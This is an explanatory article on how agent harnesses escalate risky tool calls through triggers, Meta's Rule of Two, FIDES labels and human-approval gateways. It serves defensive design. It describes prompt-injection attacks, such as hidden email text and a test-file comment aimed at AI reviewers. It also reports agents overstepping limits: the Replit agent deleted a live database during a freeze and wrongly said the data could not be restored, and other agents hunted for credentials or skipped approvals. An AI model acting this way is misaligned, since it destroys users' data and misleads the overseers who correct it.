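# Escalation paths for risky AI agent actions: human review, fresh sessions and isolated environments

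## What an agent does and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by choosing and calling tools. If someone asks why a program crashes, a chatbot can only write an answer, but an agent can open the files, run the program, change a line and run it again. It may also be able to send email, alter a database or pay an invoice, depending on what its owner has connected. Most of these steps are harmless, but some do damage that nobody can undo, so the software that runs an agent needs somewhere to send a step that should not simply go ahead. Sending a step elsewhere in this way is called escalation. The step can go to a person, to a new run of the agent that has not read what the old one read, or to an environment where it can do little harm.

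### The loop

The model only takes in and produces text, and cannot run anything itself. The software around it, called the harness, feeds it text, carries out its requests and can hold them back. For example, Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, which defines Claude as the model and Claude Code as the harness around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes step by step how OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, works.

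The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then either writes a message to the user, which ends the turn, or makes a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as list the files in a folder. The harness carries out each call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, repeating this until the model writes a message instead. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

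The context window is all the text the model reads when it chooses its next step, and it has a maximum size. A session is one continuous run over a single context that grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, partly so that the company can reuse earlier computation. The growing context matters for safety because at step 90 the model still reads a web page that the agent fetched at step 4, unless the harness has replaced the long context with a summary (compaction).

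An agent usually has the same access as its user. Anthropic says Claude can run any command that the user could run in the terminal, which includes commands that delete things or connect to other machines.

### Where the harness can step in

The most useful point to stop an action is after the model requests it and before it runs. The harness can then apply a fixed rule, run an automated check, or show the user a permission prompt, a dialog that asks whether to allow that one call. Claude Code also lets users attach hooks, which are their own handlers that run at set points, such as just before a tool call, without depending on the model to trigger them.

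Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran commands or modified files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of the company's plans would instead start with a separate classifier reviewing tool calls. The classifier blocks the calls it classifies as risky and lets the rest run without asking the user.

Stopping a call beforehand is worth the trouble because only some actions can be undone afterwards. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version. It has no snapshot of a remote database or a live website, and no tool can take back a password once it has leaked.

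The harness can also act just before a tool result joins the context. In auto mode, a probe scans file contents, web pages and command output for text that looks like an attempt to take over the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning but still passes the result, including the suspicious text, to the model.

Where a call runs is a separate choice. The same command can run on the user's laptop, next to all their files and saved logins, or inside an isolated environment (a sandbox) with limited access to either. The harness does not provide this isolation itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it. A sandbox may also cover only some tools. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Some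 newer designs run the harness separately from the sandbox where code executes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service built this way, which keeps the user's credentials out of the sandbox.

Finally, the harness can stop the whole session. This is useful because a check on individual calls can pass every one and still miss their combined effect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work on its own for very long periods took steps that looked acceptable one at a time but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded with a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to let it continue.

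### Why an agent proposes something dangerous

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager. It understands what the user wants and is trying to help, but it takes more initiative than the user would approve. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. This behaviour is hard to catch because it involves no hostile reasoning and looks like ordinary problem-solving taken one step too far.

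An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. It may believe that a resource is only for testing when other people depend on it. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's.

The third cause is prompt injection, in which text in material the agent reads redirects it from the user's task to someone else's. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, illustrates it with an email. The user asks for a summary of new mail, and one message looks like a missed-delivery notice but contains hidden text telling the AI assistant to delete as many files as it can and never mention it. The attacker has not logged in to anything, and the user has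 not been careless. The attack can work because the model receives the request and the email as one stream of text. Harnesses mark where text comes from, and Codex gives its standing instructions more weight than the user's messages, but the model can still fail to respect these distinctions. UT Austin distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker controls the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker controls a file, web page or tool output that the agent reads later. The email is an indirect injection, as are most threats to an agent working on someone's behalf.

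The last item on Anthropic's list is a misaligned model, which in the standard case means an agent that pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice. That statement now needs qualifying, because in September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and it called the behaviour misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless about harm. The tests ran without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's released models, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's long-running model is a milder example. It was instructed to post its results in one place only, but it got around the restrictions and posted them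 publicly elsewhere.

Both cases look more like overeagerness than a secret plan, which neither company describes. The agents seem to have kept going after it should have been obvious to stop, so the first and fourth causes are harder to tell apart than the list suggests.

Anthropic's defence in all four cases is to block the action, so the harness does not need to diagnose the cause before it acts. The right next step, however, depends on the cause. Letting the same agent try again is reasonable if it confused two job names, but a much worse idea if it is following instructions from a stranger's email, because the email is still in its context.

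### Three paths, and what they leave alone

In human review, a person approves or rejects a proposed step before it runs. A fresh session continues the work in a new run without the earlier session's context. An isolated environment lets the step run but limits its access to files, networks, credentials and other systems.

Human review, isolated environments and fresh sessions cannot replace one another. A person's approval does not reduce what a command can reach. After a command runs in a sandbox, the agent can still have a hostile email in its context when it proposes the next one. A new session with the old permissions can repeat the old mistake. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but it does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or close other routes by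 which they might leak.

A model can also refuse. It may recognise the hidden text in the email as an attack and carry on with the summary, or stop and ask the user a question. Better models will presumably do this more often, but the refusal depends on the judgement of the same model that has just read the attacker's text. UT Austin objects that relying on instructions alone "asks the attacked component to police itself". The harness triggers an escalation from outside the model, so it still happens when the model has concluded that the step is justified.

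Logging comes too late to count as a way of stopping an agent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two measures the company took after the first three of its incidents came to light. The first was a classifier that monitors test runs as they happen. When a model tries to break out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The second was a review of transcripts from recent tests, using automated monitors to find out what had already happened. The review found misconfigured sandboxes that needed fixing, but it could not stop calls that had already run. OpenAI asks investigators to separate unsafe attempts that a control blocked from unauthorised effects that went through, and a good log lets them tell which occurred.

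A plain block is closer to escalation, but it doesn't always involve the user. When Claude Code's classifier denies a call, the denial goes back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer route. The user gets involved if the agent asks for approval, or once the classifier has blocked three calls in a row or twenty in one session. Until then, the call has failed but hasn't been escalated.

### A stranger's pull request

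An exercise that UT Austin gives its students covers most of this. An agent is reviewing a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code, from an unknown contributor. The project's code repository also contains a deploy credential, a secret that lets anyone who has it release software to the project's live systems. The agent plans to run the pull request's tests and fetch documentation for the packages its code uses.

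Both requests are ordinary, and a reviewer who can do neither will not be much use. But tests are programs, and the stranger may have written or altered these. Running them means running a stranger's code with whatever access the agent's shell has. A test could read the deploy credential and send it to an outside server without anyone having to fool the model.

The model can also be fooled, because the agent has to read the pull request to review it. An example attack in the same UT Austin slides uses a comment in a test file, addressed to AI reviewers. The comment says that the project's automated testing first needs a "diagnostics bundle" and supplies a command to run, which would upload the user's private login key to an outside address. Fetching documentation adds slightly to the exposure, because it requires a network connection and brings in more text that the user did not write.

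It could also go wrong with a contributor who means no harm. Suppose the tests fail because they need to log in to some service. Anthropic's incident log records a similar case, in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials. In this repository, the search would find the deploy credential, and an agent working only to get the tests to pass might try it.

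The students must name the untrusted source, the asset to protect, the dangerous sink (where the agent's action could do harm) and a plausible failure. For the malicious test, these are the contributor's code, the deploy credential, the network connection and a stolen credential. The students must then pick the minimum set of controls and write the sentence they would require before the agent crosses the boundary.

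## Which actions should trigger an escalation

An agent reviewing a stranger's pull request may make dozens of tool calls, and a person who had to approve every one would save little work over doing the review by hand. The harness should therefore stop only some calls, and the condition that stops a call is called a trigger. A trigger can depend on what the action would do, on whether the action belongs to the task the user gave, or on where the text in the agent's context came from. Each kind of trigger misses cases that another catches, so a harness that relies on only one will miss risky actions in predictable ways.

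### What the action can do

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) in May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies recommend that organisations classify agent actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and that a person approve those where an error would have serious consequences. Their examples are resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the organisation's network. They also want any request to delete logs held until a person has reviewed it.

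Reversibility depends on whether someone can restore the earlier state, and how much effort or expense that takes. Blast radius is the harm an action can still do after all enforced limits have applied, including harm to people who never used the agent. A trigger based on effect needs to include both, because neither determines the other. Deleting the only copy of a scratch file is irreversible but may hurt nobody, while a wrong setting on a live online shop can be fixed in ten minutes and still turn away every customer in that time.

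An escalation rule also needs to account for what an agent can do in several steps. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If a harness requires human review only for payments above $150, an agent that can make 500 payments of $100 has a maximum completed effect of $50,000.

A useful trigger has to depend on the call's target, because the tool's name isn't enough to classify the call. @IT, a Japanese trade publication, describes a case from December 2025 in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old repository. The agent ran a recursive delete command that covered the user's whole home directory and permanently erased data, including the Mac's password store. The same command would have done what the user wanted if it had targeted only a folder of old packages.

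This approach can miss risky reads, because a read can leak a secret without changing anything. Suppose the agent opens a configuration file that contains passwords. The passwords are now in the context, and if the model runs on another company's servers, the harness may send them there with the next prompt. Fetching a web page can be worse, because a web address can carry data. If the address ends in a stolen password, the request delivers that password to whoever runs the site. The harness has to classify a read by what it reveals and to whom.

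### Whether anyone asked for it

OpenAI gives an example with no attacker and an effect that looks acceptable. An agent that processes invoices detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

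An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, according to OpenAI, and conventional software would stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. An agent may instead infer that the renewal supports its task. A trigger based on authority would stop the renewal and let the ordinary invoices through.

A designer who had thought of contracts in advance could have written an effect rule for them. With the authority trigger, nobody has to think of every bad outcome, because anything outside the task needs permission. But users describe tasks loosely. "Deal with the invoices" leaves it unclear whether the agent may email a supplier about a missing order number. OpenAI's approach turns the user's request into a token that records the permitted purpose and scope. The agent exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and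 action, so other software can enforce those limits. This works as far as someone can write the scope down beforehand. For the rest, a person or a model has to judge what the user meant, which makes authority the hardest of these triggers to automate.

Authority also depends on who is asking. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to do so. A malicious insider tells it to apply the patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A check on whether the user requested the step would allow the deletion, because the insider explicitly asked for it. The insider lacked permission to delete logs but used the agent's, a pattern security engineers call a confused deputy. The trigger has to compare the step with the requester's rights as well as with the wording of the request.

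Checking a user's authority does not catch mistaken orders from authorized users. If an administrator tells the agent to drop a database that she mistakenly believes is a test copy, the action is within both the task and her rights, so only a trigger based on the action's effect would stop it.

### What the agent has read

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a third kind of failure. An agent sorts bug reports for a public code project. It can read files, so that it can quote the relevant code, and post comments. An attacker files a report about a failed build and adds a fake system message at the bottom, which tells the agent to open the file containing the project's secrets and post the contents as a reply.

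This agent's job includes reading files and posting comments, so a check of whether it is authorised to act could easily allow both calls. A list of dangerous effects might not include them. The warning sign came earlier, when a stranger's text entered the context. A trigger based on provenance records this and treats later sensitive calls differently, whether or not the model has recognised the attack.

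A trigger based on untrusted text does not catch the subscription renewal, where no stranger was involved. It can also fire far too often, since an agent that does research on the web has untrusted text in its context nearly all the time. Most of the design work on provenance has gone into deciding what the agent should no longer be allowed to do once untrusted text enters its context.

### Meta's Rule of Two

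Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple answer. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The reasoning is that the worst attacks need all three in sequence: hostile text gets in, the agent reaches something valuable, and then it sends that out or alters it. Blocking any one step keeps the attack from finishing. Because the rule concerns what the agent could do, a designer can apply it before the agent has run.

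Meta illustrates it with Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that summarises new mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. With all three properties the attack works. Meta describes three ways to prevent it:

- **[BC]:** Email-Bot processes only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches its context.
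- **[AC]:** Email-Bot reads anything but has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- **[AB]:** Email-Bot reads anything and can see the inbox, but it can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

These configurations differ a great deal in how useful they leave the product. In [BC] the user gets no help with mail from strangers, and an attacker who takes over a friend's account still gets through. In [AC] there is no real inbox to manage. [AB] interrupts the user but keeps most of the usefulness, which is presumably why Meta also chooses it for a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details. That assistant must ask before it books or pays a deposit. It may also visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself, so that it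 can't leak a password in a page request.

The other two configurations suit different work. Meta's example of [AC] is a research assistant that fills in forms and visits arbitrary sites from a sandboxed browser with no saved logins. Its example of [BC] is a coding agent that works on a company's internal systems. A filter admits material based on who wrote it, and people can release anything the filter wrongly holds back.

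An agent may change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts in [AC], reading the internet, then makes a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and removes its ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the context. If the harness restored communication afterwards, the agent would have all three properties, and a hostile page could exploit them. Similarly, closing the inbox doesn't remove [B] from an agent that has already read the mail, because the mail is still in the context. Meta doesn't list the other safe transitions, but tells designers to check whether an attack could get from [A] through [B] to [C].

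When a request needs all three properties, Meta requires the agent to either start a new session or work under supervision, meaning human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Including the sandbox used for the [AC] research assistant, the rule can lead to any of the three escalation paths, depending on which property the designer is willing to give up.

Meta says the rule isn't meant to cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam, or less serious results of prompt injection such as false statements in an answer. It also says a design that satisfies the rule can still fail when the user confirms a warning without reading it. If the invoice agent reads only trusted documents, it satisfies the rule as a [BC] design but can still sign the contract. Meta's examples are hypothetical, and the company reports no measurements of the rule in use.

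The rule's best-known critic, the software developer Simon Willison, also supports it. Meta built on his earlier description of a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because his trifecta covered only data theft, whereas property [C] also includes changing state. Later, in a forum thread of the same title, where he posts as simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marks untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as "safe". He argued that this pair can do harm even without private data, and that making an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

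Willison's objection seems right about harm to outsiders. Meta could reply that any system worth protecting counts as sensitive under [B], so an agent with only [A] and [C] has nothing important to damage, but that defence works much less well for outsiders than for the agent's owner. The research assistant sends many requests to arbitrary addresses, and a hostile page could direct them at someone else's website or have the agent fill a stranger's contact form with abuse. A designer who follows the rule therefore still needs an effect trigger for harm to outsiders.

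A commentary with the same title as Meta's post, *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), raises the narrower question of whether [C] includes changes to the agent's own notes. The commentator guesses that it does not. If so, notes saved by the agent might carry hostile text into a new session that reads them, and that session would not be as clean as the exception assumes.

### Labels that follow the text

The Rule of Two restricts a whole session based on what the agent might read, while FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) tracks what the agent has actually read and decides on each call separately. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and based it on a paper by Costa and colleagues.

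Every piece of content in FIDES has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which is public, private or, for the most sensitive material, user identity. The developer of a tool chooses the labels for its results. In the bug-report agent, the tool that reads reports labels each one untrusted, since anyone can write one, and public if the project is public.

FIDES then combines labels as the agent works, always keeping the more restrictive one. One untrusted report among nine trusted files makes the context untrusted, and one private file makes it private. The combined label reflects everything the model has read so far in the run, which is sensible because a model can follow a hostile instruction without copying any of it into the tool call.

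In FIDES, each sensitive tool has a rule for what context it accepts. For example, the tool that writes files accepts no untrusted context, and the tool that posts comments accepts only public context. Before a tool runs, FIDES checks its rule against the context's current labels. If they conflict, FIDES blocks the call or, if the developer has chosen this option, asks a human to approve it.

When the agent reads the attacker's report, its context becomes untrusted. If the model then obeys the fake system message and opens the file of secrets, FIDES allows the call but labels the result private. When the agent tries to post the secrets in a public comment, FIDES blocks it because the context is now private. The user sees a prompt that names the tool and the label responsible. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a file instead, the write tool would have refused because of the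 untrusted report.

This approach works well for reads that look harmless. The agent may open the file, but after that it needs permission to publish anything. This holds even if the model never detects the attack.

Microsoft is not quite consistent about the comment tool. Early in its post, it says that FIDES refuses to post while any untrusted content is in scope, but in the code and the worked attack, the private label stops the comment. As declared, the tool has a confidentiality limit but no integrity limit, so a hostile report could presumably still get the agent to post something false or abusive that contains no secret. Willison raised the same objection to a different system.

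Developers can also use a stricter approach, the default in FIDES, which hides untrusted text from the main model and gives it a reference instead. When the agent needs a summary, a second model with no tools reads the original text and writes one, which FIDES labels untrusted. The main model then never reads the fake system message, but the agent needs a second model call and has to work from summaries.

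Microsoft calls the enforcement deterministic, and the check itself is, but it is only reliable if the labels are correct. A tool that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Microsoft's example also labels files read from the project as trusted, which would be a mistake in the pull request from the previous section, where the stranger wrote the test files. There the label would have to depend on who wrote each file, not on which tool opened it.

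The other weakness is excess caution. Once an untrusted report enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the report. In a long session, a growing number of sensitive calls will therefore trigger a prompt, including many unrelated to the report. Microsoft acknowledges this and is considering labels that expire. Its post gives no figures for attacks stopped or false alarms, so it doesn't show how well the mechanism works on real projects.

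### When asking is worth the interruption

A short calculation helps decide how serious an action must be before the harness interrupts someone. Let p be the chance that the action is unwanted, L the loss if an unwanted action runs, q the chance that a reviewer catches it, and c the loss from asking.

If the harness lets the action run, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, it pays c every time, and an unwanted action still gets through when the reviewer misses it, which adds p × (1 − q) × L. Asking is cheaper when

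c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L,

and subtracting the second term from both sides gives

p × q × L > c.

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unwanted, an unwanted action loses the company $20,000, a reviewer catches half of the unwanted actions, and each interruption costs $1. Then p × q × L is 0.001 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $10, which is more than the $1 cost of asking. Over a thousand such actions, the company spends $1,000 on prompts and avoids an expected $10,000 in losses, though on average 999 of the prompts are for actions that were fine.

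The next table keeps c at $1 and changes the other values. Apart from one catch rate, the new figures are only illustrations.

| Situation | p | q | L | p × q × L | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10.00 | Yes |
| Less attentive reviewer | 0.001 | 0.136 | $20,000 | $2.72 | Yes |
| Effect easy to undo | 0.001 | 0.5 | $200 | $0.10 | No |
| Easy to undo, but a stranger's text is in the context | 0.02 | 0.5 | $200 | $2.00 | Yes |

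The 13.6% in the second row is the share of dangerous commands that people stopped in an Anthropic trial, according to @IT. In the starting case, the break-even value of q is 5%, and the company would do better not to ask a reviewer who falls below that.

In this calculation, reversibility and blast radius determine L, while doubts about authority and untrusted text raise p. A step can therefore deserve a prompt because it is very harmful or because it is rather likely to be wrong. A harness that checks only for harm will miss the last row.

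*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) describes how software that shares control with its user can decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. Comparing the expected value of the three options gave two probability thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between them and acted above the upper one. Horvitz was mainly concerned with unwelcome help, and his formula has no separate term for a user who says yes without noticing what they have agreed to. A formula for agents needs that term, because a prompt that nobody reads takes time without preventing any harm.

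The simple version leaves out some costs. Reviewers sometimes refuse a step that the user wanted. If they do so with probability f, and the step is worth V, the right-hand side becomes c + (1 − p) × f × V. With f at 1% and V at $50, that adds about 50 cents, which doesn't change the decision in the starting case but would in a closer one. The value of q also changes as prompts accumulate, because people pay less attention. Each extra prompt makes the others less effective, so a harness that applied the formula to every call separately would ask too often.

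Nobody knows p very well either. An operator might estimate it from past sessions for honest mistakes, but an attacker chooses when to act and can try again after a failure. A low rate in last month's logs is therefore weak evidence about a context that now contains a stranger's text. There are also losses for which no one will accept a dollar figure. The formula works best for the middle range of actions, with fixed rules for the extremes.

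### Who sets the trigger

The agent seems well placed to decide when to ask a person, because it has read the request and the files. It may be the only part of the system that could recognize that a renewal is a contract, since a fixed rule covers only the cases its author thought of. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person.

But an agent that decides when to ask has to estimate p for its own action, and that estimate is least reliable when the agent is mistaken or a hostile email has redirected it, which are the cases that matter.

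The best-known example is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, which runs a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Its directives included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware, and the deletion removed live records for 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

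Lemkin had warned the agent repeatedly, but accounts differ on what he was warning against. @IT connects his eleven warnings with the deletion. The Register's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, describes a database of 4,000 invented people and then gives his remark that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS". In the same report, Lemkin complains that the agent later broke the freeze again. In either account, written instructions failed to stop the agent more than once.

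Nothing seems to have enforced the freeze. In response to complaints about it, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was working on a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. He also announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones and improvements to the system for restoring data. These measures limit what the agent can do, whatever it concludes about its instructions.

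The agent was also wrong about reversibility. It told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it himself. This error overstated the damage, but an agent could just as easily report a backup that doesn't exist. Someone who has tested the backups should therefore set L. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" deserves little weight, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without access to the cause.

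A second case, at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is harder to interpret because the parties disagree. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relays a Financial Times report that engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes in December 2025, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a system used by customers was down for 13 hours. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that, according to employees, the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person operating them, and the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required. The Decoder quotes a senior employee who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

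Amazon rejects much of this. It says the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to analyse their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company denies that a second event affected AWS. It had told reporters that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

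The employees are anonymous and Amazon has a product to protect, so either account may be incomplete. But the dispute over blame hardly matters for choosing triggers, because both sides agree that the permissions were too broad. If a single misconfigured role was enough to allow the deletion, no separate rule based on the action's effect blocked it. Amazon has since added such a rule by requiring peer review for access to production systems, whether a person or an agent proposes the change.

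The Five Eyes agencies also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when human approval is required. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated in August that people should review, approve and monitor what agents do. An agent can still ask for approval on its own initiative. It should be able to add escalations that the rules don't require, but never waive those that they do. OpenAI similarly says that a model that reviews actions may point out ambiguity and recommend escalation, but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

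External rules can also fail by being too crude. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work may push users towards tools with less oversight, so it wants operators to be able to see which boundary stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that other agents approve actions of moderate consequence, and that the most serious actions require both the agents' agreement and a person's approval.

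Rules also go out of date. The agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision that no longer fits the situation. OpenAI describes a connection to an outside service that was read-only when the company approved it but can write after an update. A trigger that still classifies the connection as read-only will let the writes through, so OpenAI recommends blocking any newly exposed action until the responsible owner has reviewed it.

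## What a human approval has to contain

When a trigger sends a tool call to a person for approval, the approval must identify that person and permit one stated action, on stated terms, for a limited time. It is valid only if the action that runs is the one the person saw.

Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an agent that asks an employee to approve an order for replacement machinery. The employee sees the supplier, the quantity and a maximum price. A face scan confirms who she is, but the approval also has to record that she permits this quantity from this supplier, up to this price, for perhaps the next five minutes.

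*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes two tests for a human approval. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. The second test comes from European payment rules, which tie the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee, so that changing either invalidates the code.

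### From the held call to the record

To meet both tests, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway, a program that runs on a separate machine. Every consequential call has to pass through it. The machinery order would go through as follows.

The gateway first holds the call. Software has to enforce the hold, since written instructions did not stop Replit's agent. The gateway then rewrites the call in a standard form that lists the tool, every argument and every recipient, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. The agent gets back only a reference number.

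The system must also save the task's state, since the reviewer may take a while to answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a workflow that can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

Next, the employee opens a page that the gateway sends directly to her phone, with a description built from the stored call. Tsipursky wants such a screen to show the target system, the recipient, the exact change, the money or data at stake and the consequences. It should also let the reviewer refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone with different authority. The gateway's page makes hidden characters visible, names every recipient in the title and puts the agent's explanation in a box labeled "untrusted".

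If she agrees, her phone signs the digest with a passkey, a secret key that never leaves her control. The signature ties her approval to this order. But the phone doesn't display what it is signing, so she still relies on the gateway to show her the right page.

Before an order runs, the gateway checks the signature and the time limit. If the agent has resubmitted the order with different details, the order does not run. Circumstances may also have changed during the wait. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a hypothetical employee, Emily, asks for access to a customer's dashboard. After the approver agrees, the system confirms again that Emily qualifies for access and that the approver is still entitled to grant it.

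The gateway then marks the approval as used and executes the stored order. Marking it in one indivisible step prevents two simultaneous attempts from both succeeding. Failures are harder to handle because the harness may be unable to determine whether an order arrived if the supplier's site times out. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agent actions, treats the permit as used even if the tool fails, so another attempt needs another approval. In Biometric Update's design, an identical retry returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. This spares the user another prompt, but the receiving service has to detect the repeat.

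Finally, the system records the agent, the person, the version of the proposal she saw, her decision and the result. A signed record lets an outsider verify that her key approved this order. Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten agent runtimes, the toolkits developers use to run agents, and found none that produces such a record.

### Why the agent must not answer its own request

If the agent can click its own approve button, a recorded approval isn't evidence of what a person wanted. An agent that controls the user's logged-in browser could easily do this, even if it hasn't been hijacked. The Biometric Update article describes a test of an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and within seconds tried to grant the access directly.

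An approval can also come from the wrong person, because a "yes" in a chat shows only that someone with access to the chat typed it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a red-team study, *Agents of Chaos*, in which an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

The human's answer therefore has to arrive by a route that the agent cannot write to. Biometric Update suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests and recommends a passkey or biometric check for riskier ones. A separate phone may not be necessary. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, it had no measurable benefit over a confirmation that trusted code displayed on the agent's own machine. The on-machine confirmation fails if the agent can control the machine, as a coding agent with all of its user's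 access might.

### Hard cases

**The order changes after approval.** Two minutes after the employee approves, Tsipursky's agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The approval no longer applies, so the agent has to ask again. Many runtimes do not enforce this. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test eight approval mechanisms for it, and in four of them the call could be changed between approval and execution. Three, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, resisted every change they tried, and one resisted some.

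Strict matching could be a nuisance if the employee had to approve the order again after the price fell by a dollar. The maximum price avoids this because she has seen the limit and approved any price up to it.

A command's effect can also change while its text stays the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the agent can edit the script after the user approves the command, comparing the command's text will not reveal the change. The digest would have to cover the script too, and the user would still need some way to know what the script does.

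If a user clicks "always allow", the agent can repeat that kind of action without anyone reviewing it, so the click sets a rule for actions the user hasn't seen. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* rejects this for actions that would otherwise break a sandbox's limits, and requires approval every time. It also calls for blocking some actions even if the user approves them. For instance, an agent should never be able to change its own configuration files, because they can contain commands that later run outside the sandbox.

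Kodathala and colleagues offer a more limited version, an "allow similar" option that fixes every detail except those the user explicitly allows to vary within a limit. The approval expires and can be used only a set number of times. For example, the employee might permit three more orders from the same supplier to the same address this week, each under $500.

It isn't clear how many people want standing permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people without software backgrounds set rules for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. But in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved automatic approval, which some users had enabled to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Yan's participants supervised only 18 actions, and perhaps people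 want to be asked until they find out how often they will be.

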